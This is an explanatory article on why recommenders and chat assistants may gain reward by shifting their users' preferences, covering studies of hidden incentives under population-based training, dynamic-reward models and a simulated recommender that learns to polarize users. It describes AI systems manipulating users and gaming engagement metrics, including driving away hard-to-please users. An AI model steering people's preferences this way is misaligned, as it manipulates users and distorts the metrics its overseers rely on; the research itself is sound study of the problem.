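# Incentives for personalized AI systems to shift the preferences they are optimized to satisfy

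## What does it mean for a system to gain by changing what its user wants?

Personalized AI systems, such as those behind video sites, news feeds, online shops and chat assistants, adapt what they show or say to each user. The companies that run them measure success largely through signs of satisfaction like clicks, ratings and return visits. A system can score well on these measures by serving the preferences its users already have, or by changing those preferences into ones that are easier or more profitable to serve. Researchers in machine learning and philosophy have studied the second possibility since the late 2010s.

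A preference shift is a change in what a person wants or values, whether the change is good or bad. Someone who takes up running and someone who takes up gambling have both had a preference shift.

### Scores, and how systems learn from them

A recommender system selects items for a user, such as films or posts, from a collection too large to browse. On social media, the core of the system is predicting engagement, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. The system estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each available post, and puts the likeliest at the top. Engagement is a proxy for what the company wants. The company may care more about whether the user is still around next year, but nobody has a good way to trace that back to a single post, whereas a click can be measured immediately.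 Optimizing for a proxy can have bad results. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which filled the site with clickbait thumbnails, and the company then switched to expected watch time.

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text. Further training enables the model to hold a conversation. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) describes the last stage of that training. Thousands of people rank possible answers, the system learns from the rankings a measure of what makes an answer good, and it then adjusts its behaviour to do better on that measure.

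Rankings of this kind can come from paid raters. User feedback, such as a thumbs up, a star rating, a click or a return visit, comes from the people the system serves. A paid rater typically judges an answer and moves on to the next one, but a user may rate the same assistant for months, so the assistant's answers in March can affect the ratings it gets in June.

Recommenders and assistants can both use reinforcement learning, which means learning from numerical rewards. Training shifts the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do in each situation, towards behaviour that earned more reward. The horizon is the number of future steps that count towards an action's score. With a horizon of one step, a recommended video is scored only on the click it gets. With a horizon of a month, the score also includes the viewer's later visits that month. A system has an incentive to behave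 in a certain way if doing so would raise its reward, whether or not it ever learns that behaviour.

### Ten sessions of news or quizzes

A hypothetical user opens an app ten times. News articles satisfy this user in 60% of sessions. Quiz clips satisfy the user in only 30% of sessions at first, but two sessions of them create a taste for quizzes, and after that they satisfy the user in 90% of sessions.

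If the app serves only news, the expected number of satisfied sessions is 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. If it serves only quiz clips, the expected number is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from the two poor sessions plus 8 × 0.9 = 7.2 from the rest, or 7.8 in total. If the reward is the number of satisfied sessions, steering the user towards quizzes therefore raises the expected reward by 1.8.

Now suppose a rival app leaves the user's taste unchanged but gets better at choosing articles, until its news satisfies the user 78% of the time. Over ten sessions it also earns 7.8. The reward depends only on whether the user was satisfied, so training favors neither app's policy. Judged by the taste the user had on the first day, however, ten sessions of quiz clips are worth 3.0, while the rival's news is still worth 7.8.

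A system can learn to steer its users without anyone designing or intending it. A learning algorithm tries variations on many users. Some happen to get quiz clips in their first two sessions and end up with higher totals, so training shifts the policy towards whatever those users saw, even if the code contains no reference to taste. The algorithm does have to count results beyond the two poor sessions, because one that counts a single session at a time compares 60% with 30% and keeps showing news.

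*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, *u*, and the features of the item the user picks as another list, *x*. The item's value to the user is the product *u · x*, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. A system can increase this product by offering items whose *x* better fits the user's preferences, or by changing *u*, which depends partly on what the system showed earlier. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still perform well by the usual metrics, as long as the user stayed engaged. Some values of *u* also allow the product to grow more than others, because more content exists for some tastes and because a strong liking for one kind of material can produce more engagement than a mild one.

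*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they valued in an assistant with the ratings they gave real chat assistants. Among answers to the same prompt, features the survey didn't ask about, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were correlated with ratings at least as strongly as textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. These correlations concern answers rather than changes in people's preferences, but they make it harder to assume that a high rating means the assistant gave people what they say they want.

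### Pleasing, persuading, shifting and selecting

Suppose the news app's score goes up over a year. At least four things could explain the increase, and people discussing the subject often don't distinguish them.

The app may have become better at giving the user what they already wanted, which is what a recommender is supposed to do. It learns that the user likes court reporting but not football, and it serves more court reporting. Discovery mostly works this way too. Someone who discovers a channel and watches all of it may well have had the taste all along and only needed to learn that the channel existed.

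Or the app may have changed what the user believes. A reader who sees a report that the town's water is unsafe may open more stories about water, while wanting safe water as much as before. In practice, beliefs and interests tend to change together. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite a finding that exposure to a fake news story makes people judge it more accurate, and they presume that future interest in the material also rises. A log of clicks would seldom show whether the user's beliefs or interests had changed.

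In the quiz clips example, the user's preferences themselves change. The user wants different things from the app but has learned nothing new about the world that would explain the change.

Finally, the app may have kept the users who are easy to satisfy and lost the others. Suppose it has 100 users and satisfies half of them 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the second half leave, the average rises to 90%, though nobody's tastes have changed. The total number of satisfied users falls from 70 to 45, but a company that tracks only the rate would miss this. Krueger and colleagues describe a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates, and a recommender whose measured performance improves as a result. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" covers both changed tastes and departed users, since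 in both cases the system's outputs change its future inputs. The two need different remedies, because a rule against changing anyone's tastes would not stop a system from driving away users who are hard to please.

### Preferences change anyway, and often should

A good system need not leave preferences exactly as it found them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research in which preferences change for ordinary reasons. Adolescents give unusual weight to novelty and the approval of their peers, and older people to emotionally meaningful relationships. Hunger changes how patient people are. After a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially when they had no firm preference to start with. Even the way people are asked can affect the answer, since they favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival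 rate than when they hear the matching death rate.

Some institutions exist partly to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran mention moral education, which since Aristotle has aimed to shape desire through habit, and public health campaigns and psychological treatment, which treat the desire to smoke as legitimate to change. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, so nobody would acquire those preferences if preferences never changed.

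A system that held people to their present wants would also have drawbacks. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that an assistant anchored to a user's current values may keep that user from experiences that help people grow. People also agree to have their preferences changed, as when someone takes a course to learn to enjoy poetry. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) rejects a blanket ban on preference change for this reason. Krueger and colleagues would remove a system's incentive to change preferences without giving it an incentive to preserve them, because they do not want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

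Two further terms separate neutral cases from bad ones. Influence is any effect a system has on a user's preferences, beliefs or feelings, compared with what would have happened without the system. Manipulation is influence by means the user would reject if they knew about them, such as deception or exploiting a weakness. An honest therapist, for example, influences a patient a good deal without manipulating them.

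The reward does not differ between these cases either. If the quiz clips were string quartets, a listener might enjoy 30% of them at first, acquire the taste after two sessions, and enjoy 90% from then on. The reward calculation would be identical, and many listeners would be grateful for the change.

### Russell's argument about clicks

Russell's *Human Compatible* brought this worry to a general readership in 2019. It considers the algorithms that choose content on social media, which are usually designed to maximize the probability of a click. An algorithm can do this by learning what each user likes and presenting it, but Russell argues that it can do better by making the user's tastes easier to predict. It can then choose items that are more likely to get a click, which brings in more revenue. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gains by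 moving users towards the extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism first among the consequences.

In a 2019 opinion piece for Wired, *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg traced the problem to a simple mistake by designers, who had assumed that human tastes are fixed. They called for such algorithms to be tested in stages, as drugs are before approval.

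Some steps in the argument are stronger than others. A system that maximizes clicks gains from users who reliably click, and predictability alone doesn't ensure that, since a user who reliably ignores everything is also perfectly predictable. A system gains from predictability itself only when developers score it on the accuracy of its forecasts, which is the case that Krueger and colleagues start from. The claim that making users more predictable makes them more extreme is a conjecture. Russell bases it on common sense in the Senate testimony, and in the book he concedes in passing that there might be articles that die-hard centrists would dependably click on.

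The weakest part of the case in Russell's book is the claim, stated as fact, that all this has already happened. Changing people's tastes is slow and has noisy effects, while matching their existing tastes better brings immediate gains, so the algorithms of the 2010s may have had much more to gain from matching. By 2023 Russell was more careful, writing that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders learn to manipulate, and that the companies' secrecy rules out the large experiments that would test this. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful preference influence in practice had not yet been measured.

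Despite these objections, a system can still gain by steering its user's preferences if its reward depends on the user's future satisfaction and its present actions affect what the user will want. The same incentive can arise in systems that don't optimize for clicks. Russell's proposal for safe AI is a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences, which it must learn from human behaviour. *If We Succeed* acknowledges that such a machine might gradually mould those preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and compares this to the way culture and propaganda fit people to existing power structures. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists preventing this among the open problems.

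### Why personalization sharpens the worry

A television channel has to broadcast the same programme to all its viewers, so trying to change their tastes with quiz clips might win over one in ten and irritate the rest. A personalized system can try something different with each user. It can show quizzes to one and true crime to another, and leave a third alone because that user's tastes won't change and steering would waste sessions. The more the system can learn about a user, the fewer poor sessions it needs to find out what, if anything, will change their tastes.

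Chat assistants can draw on much more information about a user than a history of clicks. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalized models but warns that a model that knows a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could select the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that user's resistance. Over a long period, such a model might shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions while appearing only to serve them. The paper calls this "preference laundering".

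Early results are mixed on how much the personal knowledge adds. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chat assistant every day for five days. One group's assistant kept summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from an intake survey, and a control group's had no personal information. How competent and useful participants found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization, although the personalized groups did differ in how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is a short time to change what anyone wants, and the trial mainly measured attitudes towards AI and advice. But if repeated use accounts for much of the change, an assistant that knows nothing about its users could affect them in some of the same ways.

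## When does a learning algorithm act on the chance to change its users?

The news app in the earlier example learns to push quiz clips only if its training counts later sessions. Myopic training, which has a one-step horizon, therefore looks like an easy way to keep a system from steering its users.

Making a learner myopic, so that it optimizes only for immediate reward, is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised the problem in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, presented at a safety workshop in 2019. The following year, Krueger and colleagues published experiments in which myopic learners came to give up present reward for later reward. The experimenters had left the rewards unchanged and only added a process that copied the most successful learners.

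### Two kinds of shift, and three things to ask about an incentive

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Other shifts have outside causes, as when a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads. Auto-induced shift takes two forms. If *x* stands for the user and *y* for what the user clicks, covariate shift is a change in *P(x)*, the mix of people who use the service, and concept shift is a change in *P(y|x)*, the chance that a given user clicks a given item. Neither is bad in itself. When a collision warning works as intended, it prevents collisions and so makes its own predictions wrong.

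Research on "performative prediction", meaning predictions that alter what they predict, uses the same division. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage system that changes which patients turn up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes algorithms that may try to anticipate such a shift so that the model still works after it. Krueger and colleagues worried instead that a learner might come to cause the shift because the shift improves its score.

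Their terms are useful well beyond their own experiments. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. Myopic training does not reward this, because the score does not include the effect of today's recommendation on who comes back tomorrow. A process that compares whole recommenders after a month of use can reward it. Even then, the recommender may not drive those users away, perhaps because working out who will leave is too difficult or because improving its predictions raises its score more.

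If a recommender does not change its users, the incentive to do so may be hidden from it, or it may not have had enough training yet to act on that incentive. To make the second explanation unlikely, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the main test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current move and on its previous one:

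| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1. If a learner has just cooperated and then defects for ten rounds, it earns 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −4. If it cooperates in all ten rounds instead, it earns 0 in each.

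If only the current round counts, the score excludes the later gain of 1, so the learner should defect every time. Despite the name, defecting is what the designers want. Cooperating corresponds to the quiz clips, which lower the score in the current session but raise it in later ones.

The learner had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted this number, giving no weight to future rewards. Learners trained this way passed the test and almost never settled on cooperation.

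A companion test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, which adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, the other number will be exactly zero instead of random in the next round. Ordinary training passed this test too.

### Why copying the best learners brings the long-term incentive back

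*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method for tuning many learners at once and applied it to tasks including game playing and machine translation. Each learner trains on its own for a set number of steps, called the interval. Then an outer loop compares their scores, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. The copies include everything the successful learners have learned, as well as their settings.

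When Krueger and colleagues put this outer loop around their myopic learners, many of the learners began to cooperate. The outer loop scored each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval, so a longer horizon does not explain the change. But that reward depends on the learner's previous move, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Steady cooperators therefore score 0 and steady defectors score −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperators.

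An example from the paper's appendix shows how this works even when the outer loop compares learners after every round. Five learners all cooperate, each in its own copy of the game, and each earns 0. Learner A switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies A over learner B. In the next round B earns 1/2, because the last move in B's game was cooperative, while A drops to −1/2. The outer loop now copies B over A, which changes nothing, since both defect.

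If the game continues by the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 in the third round and the three cooperators earn 0. The outer loop starts to overwrite the defectors, whose gain lasted only one round, and after the fifth round all five learners cooperate again.

Shorter intervals and larger populations made cooperation more common. Shorter intervals gave the outer loop more chances to copy, and larger populations made it more likely that some learner would happen to cooperate long enough to be worth copying. In experiments with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, population-based training produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

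A longer horizon can have the same effect. A control experiment replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over the interval. As expected, cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

### Q-learning can fail by itself

Correlation between past and present actions can mislead a myopic algorithm even without an outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues used a version that counted only immediate reward and acted at random a tenth of the time.

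If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the algorithm would learn to defect. But during a streak of cooperation, the learner mostly receives 0 for cooperating after cooperating, and during a streak of defection, it mostly receives −1/2 for defecting after defecting. Its estimates of the two moves' values can end up almost equal, at around −0.07 each, while it cooperates most of the time. In three of five runs shown in the paper, cooperation stayed at about 80–90%.

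The result is fragile. Across 30 runs, 10 failed in this way, and only because the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without that setup, the learners always ended up defecting. The failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so they weren't just a slow start.

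These methods evaluate learning algorithms, and it is not obvious how to apply them to a finished language model. The post *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic rewards and treating cooperation as a serious warning sign, but it reports no results. It recommends this over describing the game in a prompt, because a prompted model may simply imitate players from its training text, which would make its behavior hard to interpret.

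### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The loyalty of that type of user then changes in proportion to their interest in the top article, and loyalty affects how often such users arrive in future. Their interest in the top article's topic also rises, and their interest in other topics falls.

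The recommender was a small neural network trained only to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 learners in each of 20 trials, with and without population-based training, and started each pair of trials from the same random numbers. The outer loop compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster. The user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole user base.

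This simulation was built so that showing people a topic always increased their interest in it, so even the plain recommenders changed their users. The experiment shows that an outer loop can make the change faster and larger. It is not evidence that real readers respond as the simulated ones do.

Population-based training might also cause more drift simply because it produces better recommenders, which put more appealing articles at the top. The researchers checked this by comparing it with ordinary training at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The threshold is hard to interpret, though, because accuracy is partly a result of drift, since clicks are much easier to predict once only one type of user is left.

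The findings held across a range of settings as long as the audience began fairly mixed and its make-up changed faster than individual tastes did. In the main runs, the rate of change for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests. The authors guess that when tastes change too quickly, the learner has to keep relearning its predictions, so the outer loop gains little from the shift. The simulation's setting is realistic if people's tastes change slowly compared with how quickly they abandon a service. In that case, however, a real recommender may also gain more from losing difficult users than from changing anyone's mind.

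### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses the 1/2, but the next learner to arrive gets the extra 1. Since the outer loop ranks learners against one another, helping the next learner makes a learner less likely to be copied.

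This worked well in the unit tests. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of plain myopic training, and none of the 30 Q-learning runs ended in mostly cooperative play. The one exception was a setup with only ten learners and a comparison after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

Context swapping failed in the simulated news site. The copies began with the same users but diverged as different learners acted on them, so the best recommendations in one copy were poor in another. Swapping mostly slowed the learners without an outer loop, and it made no clear difference to the drift with population-based training. Other researchers later reused the simulation to test a training objective that ignores gains made through users' preferences.

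The method is also harder to apply outside the laboratory because it assumes that copies of the environment do not affect each other, whereas real users talk to one another and share links.

### Choosing between versions of a model

People can also run an outer loop themselves. A company that builds several versions of a model, tries them on users and keeps the one with the best metrics does by hand much of what population-based training does automatically. Companies usually do this with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare the results.

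*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chat models for AI characters, the later ones used on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning improved only the model's next reply to a fixed stretch of conversation, using a score based mainly on annotators' preferences. Meta then compared versions in seven-day A/B tests of engagement. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch beat the baseline, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much they used them. Meta also changed its reinforcement learning algorithm because the new one did better in these tests.

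Training scored single replies, but the test used to select a version scored a week of behaviour. A version that changed what users wanted early in the week and benefited later that week would have had an advantage in the test, even if no step of its training had rewarded the change.

The results don't show that this happened. The models also improved in other ways over the same period, with instruction following rising from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have liked them better for that reason. The engagement measures can't show which explanation is right. The measure of how much people used the characters averages only over those who used them at all, so it would rise if a version drove away casual users and kept the enthusiasts. The measure of regular use would probably fall in that case, so it is worth reporting both.

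The outer loop is explicit at YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that propose changes to the site's video ranking model, including changes to the reward it trains on. The agents look for the system configuration Φ that maximizes *M*(θ\*(Φ)), where θ\*(Φ) is the model that results from training with Φ, and *M* is the company's main business metrics, measured in live experiments. They run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when human engineers ran them, though engineers still review the results. One successful proposal rewrote the reward to include a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with the site, and raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

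YouTube's ranking model already optimizes for longer-term value, so the outer loop is not revealing an incentive to a myopic learner. The outer loop is weaker than population-based training in one respect, because it passes on configurations rather than learned behaviour. But it tries far more candidates than people could, and it can change the reward. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three other recent systems in which agents improve recommenders in a closed loop, so the practice is spreading.

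The design of the test determines how delayed an effect such a loop can select for. *SAGE* (2026) describes a loop for a chatbot, in which an AI agent reads conversations and rewrites the bot's instructions. Each cycle tests up to three new sets of instructions for about 48 hours, measures how many users return the next day, promotes the winner and starts again with users freshly assigned. Reassigning users works like a slow form of context swapping. If a version changes its users in a way that makes them return more often within the 48 hours, its measured return rate rises. If the change takes a month to have that effect, the users are by then spread across other versions and none of them gains an advantage, so this kind of selection should favor quick changes in users over slow ones.

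People can change what they ask an assistant to do very quickly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which the worse model wins an A/B test because of this. Both models write a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the old model succeeds on 30% of difficult emails and the new one on 70%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and people who get an excellent draft are more likely to try something difficult next. At the second request, eight in nine of the new model's remaining users bring a difficult email, compared with one in nine of the old model's. Over both requests, the old model scores 86.65% and the new one 81.1%.

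Li's analysis splits such gaps into two parts. At the second request, the new model gains 4.4 percentage points by handling the old model's mix of emails better, and loses 15.6 because its own users ask for harder things. A model could exploit the same effect to raise its success rate without improving any of its answers, by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging difficult ones. Li recommends reporting success separately for each important type of request.

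The argument is theoretical and uses invented numbers. A change in requests also isn't always a change in preferences, since someone who stops asking for help with difficult emails may still want it. Good A/B results can also hide other problems. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had passed its A/B tests.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether choosing between versions by A/B test makes a real recommender or assistant change its users more. Developers could investigate this by moving both groups of users to the same model when a test ends. If the winning version's former users kept engaging more than the other group, that version would have changed something about them, and better answers alone would not explain its win.

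## Does optimizing for long-term feedback make preference shifting more likely?

A longer horizon often strengthens the incentive to change a user's preferences, because the change takes time and the gains come later. But it can also remove the incentive for some harmful influence. A misleading headline may win a click today but lose the reader's trust for a month, and a system optimized only for today's clicks isn't penalized for the lost trust.

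The question matters more as companies train on long-term signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest began rewarding its recommenders when users engage more deeply within a session or start using the site for things beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, these rewards improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses them in several parts of its service. A recommender would presumably earn the reward for a user's new interest whether the site helped the user discover it or created it.

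### A model in which the judge can change

Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat those preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and proposed the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states of the world *s*, actions *a*, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that gives every step a number.

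The dynamic-reward version adds a set of possible states of mind for the user, each written θ. A state of mind includes anything that affects how the user judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′, as judged by a user in that state of mind. The system's actions can change both the world and θ.

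A user in one state of mind can also judge steps that happen while they are in another. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what a friend should do for them when they are drunk, and may disagree with those views once drunk.

The researchers define influence by comparison with a policy of inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. The user's state of mind may still change under inaction, and they call this pattern of change the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the user if it gives the sequence θ<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> and so on a different probability distribution than inaction would. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes the score influences the user.

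This definition is broad enough to include side effects, where the best policy changes the user even though the change itself doesn't improve the score. It is also hard to apply to a recommender, which has no obvious form of inaction because it has to show something. In an example about clickbait, the researchers treat ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Adding up satisfaction, moment by moment

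A recommender that maximizes total clicks lets the user judge each moment as it happens. Carroll and colleagues call this scoring rule real-time reward, and it is one of eight that they compare. Over a horizon of *H* steps, it is the sum

*U*<sub>RT</sub> = Σ *R*<sub>θₜ</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>), for *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. But the system's earlier actions help determine θ<sub>t</sub>, so it can raise the total by changing the person's preferences.

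In the paper's main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can push conspiracy content at him, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob scores a push at −100, while the converted Bob scores it at +100. Bob scores the first push before it has changed him, so it gets −100, and each later push gets +100.

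The table compares Bob with the earlier example of a news app whose users come to like quiz clips after two sessions. It assumes that the original Bob would rate doing nothing 0.

| Steps or sessions counted | Bob, no pushes | Bob, constant pushes | App, only news | App, only quiz clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
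| 5 | 0 | 300 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Steering Bob breaks even over two steps and produces a net gain over three or more. For quiz clips, the break-even point is four sessions, with a net gain from the fifth. If steering loses *l* in each of the first *k* steps and gains *g* in every later step, it breaks even at the horizon *H* where *kl* = (*H* − *k*)*g*, which gives *H* = *k*(1 + *l*/*g*). For the app, *k* is 2 and both *l* and *g* are 0.3, so *H* is 4. If the app could pick out users who need only one session of quizzes to acquire the taste, steering them would break even at two sessions, so better personalization can have the same effect as a longer horizon.

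One could object that the converted Bob really is satisfied, so the system has served him well. As with the string quartets, the same numbers could also result from a welcome change. Carroll and colleagues retell the story with an AI personal trainer and a tired user. She does not want to be nudged off the couch, but she is glad of the nudges once she is exercising.

But real-time reward can also favour influence that the user never wants. In another of the paper's examples, a user starts in a state of mind in which they give inaction 5 points and influence 0. Influence moves them into a state of mind in which they give inaction 25 points and influence 20. The user prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, though, constant inaction earns 15 points, whereas influencing the user twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence earns the system more because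 it leads the user to rate both actions 20 points higher.

Adding up these scores assumes that a point from one state of mind is worth the same as a point from another. This is a large assumption, and letting people adjust their scores doesn't easily fix the problem. The original Bob could protect himself by scoring the first push at −10,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the model has no rule for deciding between them.

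### Why a long enough horizon can guarantee the incentive

The paper's Theorem 1 shows that, under certain conditions, the incentive always appears once the horizon is long enough. The theorem applies to a finite setting with two reward functions, an original one and a changed one. It assumes that every action has a deterministic outcome, that the system can reach a state where it can change the user, and that the user cannot change back.

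Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Let *s*′ be the state just after the change, and let Π<sub>0</sub> be the set of policies that never change the user. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ<sub>changed</sub>) − max<sub>π₀ ∈ Π₀</sub> *r̄*(π<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>, θ<sub>original</sub>) > ε.

In words, the changed user yields more reward per step, on average, than the system could ever get from the original user. When this condition holds, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. The proof is that getting the user to change reduces total reward by a fixed amount, while the advantage afterwards grows with the number of steps and eventually exceeds that amount, however large it is.

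The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because his preferences revert when the system stops pushing them. Steering him still increases the system's long-term reward, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Real people also revert, respond unpredictably, and can change in more than two ways, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a prediction about any product.

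A "sufficiently long" horizon can also be very long. If the acquired taste for quizzes satisfied users in 61% of sessions instead of 90%, the gain over news would be only 0.01 per session, and steering would take 62 sessions to break even. A recommender with a horizon of 30 sessions would then have no incentive to steer. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, and a real learner might never detect such a small advantage in noisy feedback.

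### When a longer horizon helps

Clickbait gains clicks at first but loses them later. Suppose an ordinary headline gets a click in 60% of sessions and a clickbait headline in 80%, but clickbait leaves the reader so disillusioned that no headline has more than a 30% chance of a click in the next session. Over one session, clickbait averages 0.8 clicks and an ordinary headline 0.6. Over two sessions, starting with clickbait averages at most 1.1 clicks, while two ordinary headlines average 1.2. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example to show that even a one-step horizon can reward harmful influence.

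The system's choices depend on whether its horizon is fixed or moves forward with each session. If scoring stops on a fixed date, clickbait still scores higher in the final session, because the loss of trust comes after scoring ends. A system that looks two sessions ahead every time it chooses never reaches a final session, so it keeps choosing ordinary headlines.

Changing the horizon can therefore affect which kinds of influence are possible, which kinds are rewarded, and which later downsides count against the system. A system that looks three steps ahead can't learn a plan that takes ten, and the example of Bob and the quiz clips shows how the horizon can change which kinds of influence are rewarded. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may also make it long enough for its recommender to learn how to form habits in users.

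The effects can also combine. In one constructed case, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 8, falling by 1 each step as its appeal wears off. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive to influence.

### A recommender that learns to polarize

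These calculations show what kind of strategy would be rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating its users' opinions or preferences to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect what users want and can get more reward by doing so. The system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences.

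In their simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. When users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing political views on social media made some people more polarized.

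The recommender used Q-learning with a horizon long enough to include later clicks. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, by which time they had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Its recommendations could not polarize centrists, and it showed them centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with types of user absent from its training.

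The break-even reasoning applies here too. For a strong left user, each right-wing article initially loses about 0.3 expected clicks, and each left-wing article gains 0.35 once the user reaches the 75% limit.

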